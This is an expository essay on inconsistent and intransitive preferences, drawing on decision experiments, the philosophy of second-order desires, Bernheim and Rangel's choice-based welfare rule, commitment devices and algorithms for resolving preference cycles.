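| Second choice, safer | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. In each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option he takes, and tickets 1–11 have the same payoffs in both choices. Under his own theory, he should have ignored tickets 12–100 and chosen the same way both times. He changed his second answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error", but Allais thought the original answers contained no error.

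In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people choices like these, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and let them choose again. *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making* (Stanovich and West, 1999) describes their reasoning that the better people understand a sound rule, the more they should follow it. Breaking Savage's rule remained the most common response. The sample was small and the money imaginary, but a later experiment with 147 people and real payments got a similar result. The share of people who broke the rule was about 41% both before and after they read the arguments. Of the 60 who broke it at first, 32 switched to following it, but 33 of the other 87 switched to breaking it.

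Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people to judge themselves by rules they had endorsed. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules about choosing between gambles, including transitivity. For each rule, participants either let it make a choice for them or made the choice themselves. About 85% accepted each rule. Only about 10% accepted its opposite, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A", so they weren't just agreeing to everything.

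The participants then chose between gambles, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone:

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
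|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |

So people usually treated a breach of transitivity as a mistake in their choices. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data in *Reconsidering mistakes*, weighting people more equally. They found that, for only two of the six rules, people were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. One was transitivity. The other was that someone who picks tea from tea, coffee and juice should also pick tea when only tea and coffee are available. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, but with a smaller effect.

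Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd opposite rules had made the ordinary ones look more attractive. They left out the opposite rules and tested four ordinary ones on 237 people. They also chose gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, the slightly better gamble pays nothing on 20 of the 100 tickets, while the other pays €30 on those same tickets, so someone who dreads regret might deliberately choose the worse gamble. Everyone could revise their choices, whether or not they had accepted the rule.

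Herweg and colleagues called a breach intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and finally rejected it, and a mistake if the person came to accept the rule and follow it. Of the breaches that fitted either description, about 70% were intentional. Intentional breaches outnumbered mistakes for transitivity too. But if people choose in a circle to avoid regret, their choices may not form a real cycle, because regret, like Maurice's cowardice, depends on what the person turned down.

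These experiments show that people often see a cycle as a mistake when it serves no purpose, and often defend it when it does. They are weaker evidence about inconsistencies that people can't remove, since participants could remove any of the ones in the experiments with a few clicks. The closest case is the 37% of conflicts in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment in which people kept both the rule and the choices that broke it. Some may have seen a problem and decided to live with it, but many were probably just tired. In a version where making one's own choice instead of accepting a rule cost $1, people had more conflicts to review, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33% of the first conflicts to 65% of the last.

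## Deciding which part's preference to act on

Martin decides at breakfast that he won't smoke today. That afternoon he lights a cigarette, and by evening he regrets it. The first commenter in the 2024 exchange about smoking would say that Martin's craving rests on a false prediction. The second would say that the craving and the regret both rest on true beliefs, one about the relief and the other about the harm, and differ only in their aims.

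The second commenter added that a cigarette can give smokers a break, some company and a brief sense of control, and that many people who say they want to quit for their health may mainly want to avoid disapproval. By making visible attempts to stop, they can keep smoking and escape some of the blame. Even when health is the real concern, no objective standard determines how much future illness a present pleasure is worth.

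The first commenter replied that being rational means acting in line with the overall values one would state after reflection, and guessed that more than 90% of smokers value their health. On this view, the craving is like a weak chess program that has the same goal as a strong one but follows cruder, short-term rules. But we can compare two chess programs by having them play each other, because both are designed to win. There is no agreed standard for comparing Martin's craving with his regret, so anyone who sides with one of them needs some other reason.

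### The preference a person wants to have

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about other desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. When he gives in, Frankfurt thinks, a force other than his own will has moved him. A willing addict is glad to be moved by the same craving. For smokers, the answer then depends on which desire the smoker wants to be moved by, not on other people's opinions about health. Martin should side with his regret if he wants to be rid of the craving's influence, and with the craving if he is content to be a smoker.

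The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire. If two second-order desires conflict, we may need a third-order desire to choose between them, and so on. Frankfurt answered that people can commit themselves so decisively to a desire that no further question arises. But Martin makes such a commitment every morning and still has conflicting preferences.

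Huckleberry Finn is a harder case. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, but he has learned to regard this as stealing. He sets out to hand Jim over, finds that he can't, and despises himself for his weakness. Huck wants to be a boy who would turn Jim in, so siding with the desire he wants to have means siding with the slave owners. Frankfurt was explaining what makes a will free, and he could say that Huck's sympathy is the better motive even though Huck doesn't endorse it. But in that case, a person's endorsement of a desire doesn't settle whether to act on it. Martin's wish to quit may also have come from other people, as the second commenter suspected.

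### The long view and the better reasoner

The long-run planner in the economists' models has a different claim to authority: it takes Martin's whole life into account, while the craving concerns only the next ten minutes. But people who plan ahead may not know what the experience they are planning for will be like. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote several essays on self-command in the 1980s, discussed a woman who tells her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during the birth even if she asks for it, and then asks for it during labour.

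In 1984 the psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked a small group of women about using anaesthetic during childbirth. They tended to prefer doing without it a month before the birth and in early labour, wanted it during active labour, and again preferred doing without it a month afterwards. They preferred to avoid anaesthetic on three of the four occasions, but active labour was the only one when they were feeling the worst of the pain.

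*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes the same disagreement among economists. Some trust the earlier choice because choosing in advance protects people from lapses of self-control. Others trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel think economists can't settle this by looking at choices alone, or by counting them, since a rare situation may be the one in which people judge best.

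Perhaps we should side with whichever part reasons better. There is some evidence for this in cases of addiction. Bernheim and Rangel argue from neuroscience that the brain has a system for learning which cues go with which rewards, and that repeated use of an addictive drug makes this system malfunction when the person meets cues linked to the drug. Someone who chooses at that moment is relying on a bad forecast. If this is true of Martin, the second commenter conceded too much to the craving. The cigarette does bring relief, but perhaps less than the craving leads him to expect. To check, he could rate how good he expects his four o'clock cigarette to be, then rate it again after smoking it. If it falls short day after day, the craving does involve a mistake about the facts.

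If the two ratings match, better reasoning may not help. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no formula for choosing between them based on these facts. If there isn't, he can take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without breaking any rule of reasoning.

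### Taking no side

Schelling doubted that either side of such a conflict is the real person. In one of his essays, a man who gave up smoking three months ago finds a packet that a visitor has left behind. He puts it in his jacket, intending to return it the next day, but twenty minutes later he flushes the cigarettes down the toilet. Most of us sympathise with him, but he is acting against his later self, who may want those cigarettes that evening. Schelling noted that the law gives people little help in binding their later selves, because anyone who makes a promise to himself can also release himself from it.

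Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, defends the preferences of the moment. On a hot day he goes into a shop for a newspaper and sees some chilled sweet drinks. He is thirsty but dislikes sweetness. He hesitates, then buys one. Had the drinks been on a lower shelf, he would have left without one. He has no settled preference for the drink, but he values being able to buy what he wants when he wants it, and he still holds that value on reflection. Sugden allows that people may also accept some restrictions on their choices.

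This attitude suits a shopkeeper better than an obstetrician, who has to either give the anaesthetic or withhold it, and so act on one of the woman's preferences. Doctors can't easily tell a lapse from a change of mind, so it may be sensible for them to follow the latest request. But that rule favours the woman's preference during labour over the one she had when she made the plan.

### Ranking only what choices never dispute

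Bernheim and Rangel propose a way to respect all of a person's choices at once. Their rule ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose Martin has three ways to spend his break, and that at each time of day he would follow this ranking from any menu:

| When he chooses | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | Walk | Fresh cigarette | Stale cigarette |
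| Four o'clock | Fresh cigarette | Stale cigarette | Walk |

Martin never takes a stale cigarette when he could have a fresh one, so the rule ranks fresh above stale. But at breakfast he picks the walk over either cigarette, and at four he picks either cigarette over the walk. The rule therefore doesn't rank the walk against either cigarette. We can use it to criticise a colleague who swaps Martin's fresh cigarette for a stale one, but not to decide whether Martin should smoke.

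Bernheim and Rangel prove that in cases like this, where each situation has its own consistent ranking and the person could face any menu in each, their rule gives the same results as requiring every part to agree. But their rule uses only the person's choices, so it doesn't assume that the parts exist.

The rule also works when choices within a single situation are inconsistent. Samira's choices have the same pattern as Bernheim and Rangel's example. They go in a circle when she compares holidays in pairs, but she picks the Alps from all three. The rule ranks the Alps above Barcelona and Barcelona above Crete. It doesn't rank the Alps against Crete, because she picks Crete when those are the only two options and the Alps when Barcelona is available too.

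So the ranking need not be transitive, but it cannot contain a cycle. If it ranked every holiday in a group below some other holiday in that group, Samira could not choose anything from the whole group, and she has to choose something. This argument depends on knowing her choice from all three. If we knew only her choices between pairs, the rule would reproduce her cycle.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice. To rank the remaining pairs, then, we have to disregard some of the person's choices. Asking Martin which of his choices should count does not settle the question, because he has to answer at some particular time. If he answers at breakfast, he is judging from a distance, and whether to trust such judgements is the point in dispute. If we ask him which answer to trust, we then have to decide which of his replies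 to that question to trust, and so on. Watson found the same regress in Frankfurt's theory.

They would instead discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, and nobody concludes that they want a car to hit them. By this standard, we could disregard Martin's choice at four o'clock if the sight of the packet distorts his forecast, but not just because he regrets the choice.

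### Whether there is a rational person inside

An economist can try to correct people's choices by working out what they would choose if they made no errors, and treating that as what they really want. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification". It makes sense only if people would have consistent preferences once the errors were gone. Infante and colleagues object that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that no psychological theory explains how such an agent would form its preferences.

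In one experiment they cite, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference in wording doesn't seem like a good reason for the mug's value to double, but the experiment doesn't show which figure is wrong. It also doesn't help to identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective system that some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. If that system evolved later to support the automatic one, it may not be able to make every decision by itself.

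They accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying a higher tariff for the same electricity. They also say a two-system model may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Their objection is therefore weaker in Martin's case than in Joe's.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, defends purification against them. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, reports that Hausman agrees there is no inner rational agent but denies that anyone needs one. Hausman imagines someone who generally cares about her health, knows that sugar is bad for it, and regrets every sugar binge. In his view, these ordinary facts about her are enough to show that she would choose fruit over cake if she were rational.

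In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues give Joe the same regrets but add that he values small pleasures and a little spontaneity. In front of the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. His regrets depend on what he is attending to, so they don't reveal a single underlying preference.

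Which of them is right about a particular person depends partly on whether that person regrets resisting as well as giving in. If Martin regrets nearly every cigarette he smokes and hardly ever regrets one he went without, Hausman can point to a difference between the two kinds of regret that is absent in Joe's case, and we can observe it without assuming an inner agent. We should ask Martin at four the next day as well as in the evening, since in the evening he may be in the same calm mood in which he made his resolution.

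Beck offers another way to do without the inner agent, defining people's purified preferences as the ones they would have if they were coherent, whatever process produced those preferences. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but coherence alone doesn't determine which dessert Joe should choose, since he could become coherent by always choosing cake or by always choosing fruit.

### Locks, bargains and conversations

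Martin may have to act before anyone settles which part has authority. At breakfast he could use a commitment device, as Irene does when she padlocks her refrigerator. In a study published in 2010, the economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested one with smokers in the Philippines. Smokers could deposit money in an account for six months, and they lost it to charity if a urine test then showed nicotine. Only 11% of those offered the account signed up, but the whole group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the effect persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. The device evidently works for some smokers, but that doesn't show that the person who signed up had the right to bind the person who later wanted a cigarette.

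Bargaining requires finding out what each side wants. If Martin's craving is partly for a break and some company, he could go outside with his colleagues and leave the cigarettes upstairs. If he still wants to smoke, he might allow himself one on Fridays, which works only if he trusts himself to keep to Fridays. A commenter in the 2024 discussion favoured such compromises because constantly overriding short-term impulses doesn't work well for most people. But the outcome of a bargain depends on how strong each side is, as well as how good its reasons are. A craving that can ruin Martin's afternoon will get better terms than a mild worry about his lungs, even if the worry concerns something more important.

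In a series of forum essays that began in 2019, Kaj Sotala described a method of dialogue between parts, based on Internal Family Systems, a therapy that Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s. Sotala argues that people often fail to change a habit because some of their parts aren't convinced that they should, so finding out what worries those parts is more useful than giving them orders. Martin would focus on his urge to smoke, ask what it is for and what he fears would happen without it, and listen without arguing for the other side. If he remembered a first job where only smokers were allowed to leave their desks, he could compare that memory with his present office, where anyone can take a break.

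If an outdated fear is behind the urge, the conflict may disappear without anyone deciding which part should win. If both predictions are true, as the second commenter thought, the conversation can at best lead to a bargain. It also matters who asks the questions. Another forum writer suggests that what people take for their rational side is often one emotional part using arguments to attack another, and points out that people who break a diet tend to get angry with themselves, which isn't very rational.

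Few trials have tested such therapies. Nancy Shadick and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to Internal Family Systems or to an education programme. After nine months, the therapy group had less pain and better physical function. A year later, they still reported less joint pain and fewer symptoms of depression, but no lasting improvement in anxiety. In a small 2017 trial with depressed female students, the therapy worked about as well as standard talking treatments.

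An older experiment comes closer to Martin's problem. In 1986, Clarke and Greenberg studied 48 people struggling with a decision. Some of them spoke for each side of the conflict in turn, moving between two chairs. This reduced indecision more than training in problem-solving did. But none of these trials tested whether people's choices became more consistent. Talking to one's parts could also help even if the parts are only a convenient way of describing competing desires.

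### Calculating a consistent ranking

An algorithm could also turn inconsistent preferences into consistent ones. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023) summarises an investigation of such algorithms. The full study, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, represents each preference as an arrow between two options and compares two methods. The first looks for the ranking that requires adding or removing the fewest arrows. The second scores every option so that the differences between scores fit the arrows as closely as possible, then ranks the options by score.

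Suppose Samira also considers Dublin and now prefers the Alps to Crete. She also prefers the Alps to Barcelona, Barcelona to Crete and Dublin, and Crete to Dublin, but she prefers Dublin to the Alps. The first method reverses only her preference for Dublin over the Alps, giving the ranking Alps, Barcelona, Crete, Dublin. Because she has compared every pair, the second method scores each option by its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of options. The Alps and Barcelona each score ¼, and Crete and Dublin each score −¼. The second method therefore ties the Alps with Barcelona, although she prefers the Alps. For her original cycle of three holidays, the first method gives three rankings, each reversing one of her preferences, and the second ties all three holidays.

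The study judges the methods by seven criteria:

| Criterion | Fewest changes | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Can produce every consistent ranking | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves consistent preferences alone | Yes | Yes |
| Stays fast with many options | No known fast method | Yes |
| Gives a single answer | No | Yes, if ties are allowed |
| Keeps the number of answers manageable | No | Yes, if ties are allowed |
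| Preserves every consistent subset in some answer | No | No |
| Keeps a group on top if all its members beat all other options | Yes | Not proved |

With five options, the first method gives a single answer for only about 10% of possible patterns of arrows, and it gives more than nine answers on average.

The sixth criterion applies to people who are inconsistent overall but consistent about some things. Someone with muddled preferences about food may still have a clear ranking of fruit, and at least one of the answers should preserve that ranking. The study proves that no method can always do this while keeping the number of answers manageable, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of options.

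To see why, take ten separate cycles of three options each, and suppose the person prefers everything in the first cycle to everything in the second, and so on. A consistent subset can include at most two options from each cycle. There are three ways to pick two options from a cycle, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 consistent subsets of the largest size. But any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so it can preserve at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these subsets. Preserving them all takes at least 58 rankings. With thirty cycles, it takes more than 190,000, so a method that has to list them all can't be fast either.

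Both methods fail for Martin, even though he has only two options. His breakfast choice gives an arrow from the walk to the cigarette, and his choice at four gives an arrow back. The first method can remove either arrow, so it returns both rankings. The second gives the two options the same score. The study treats a pair of opposite arrows as indifference, but Martin isn't indifferent at breakfast or at four. To rank one option above the other, he would have to give one arrow more weight, and neither method provides a way to choose which.
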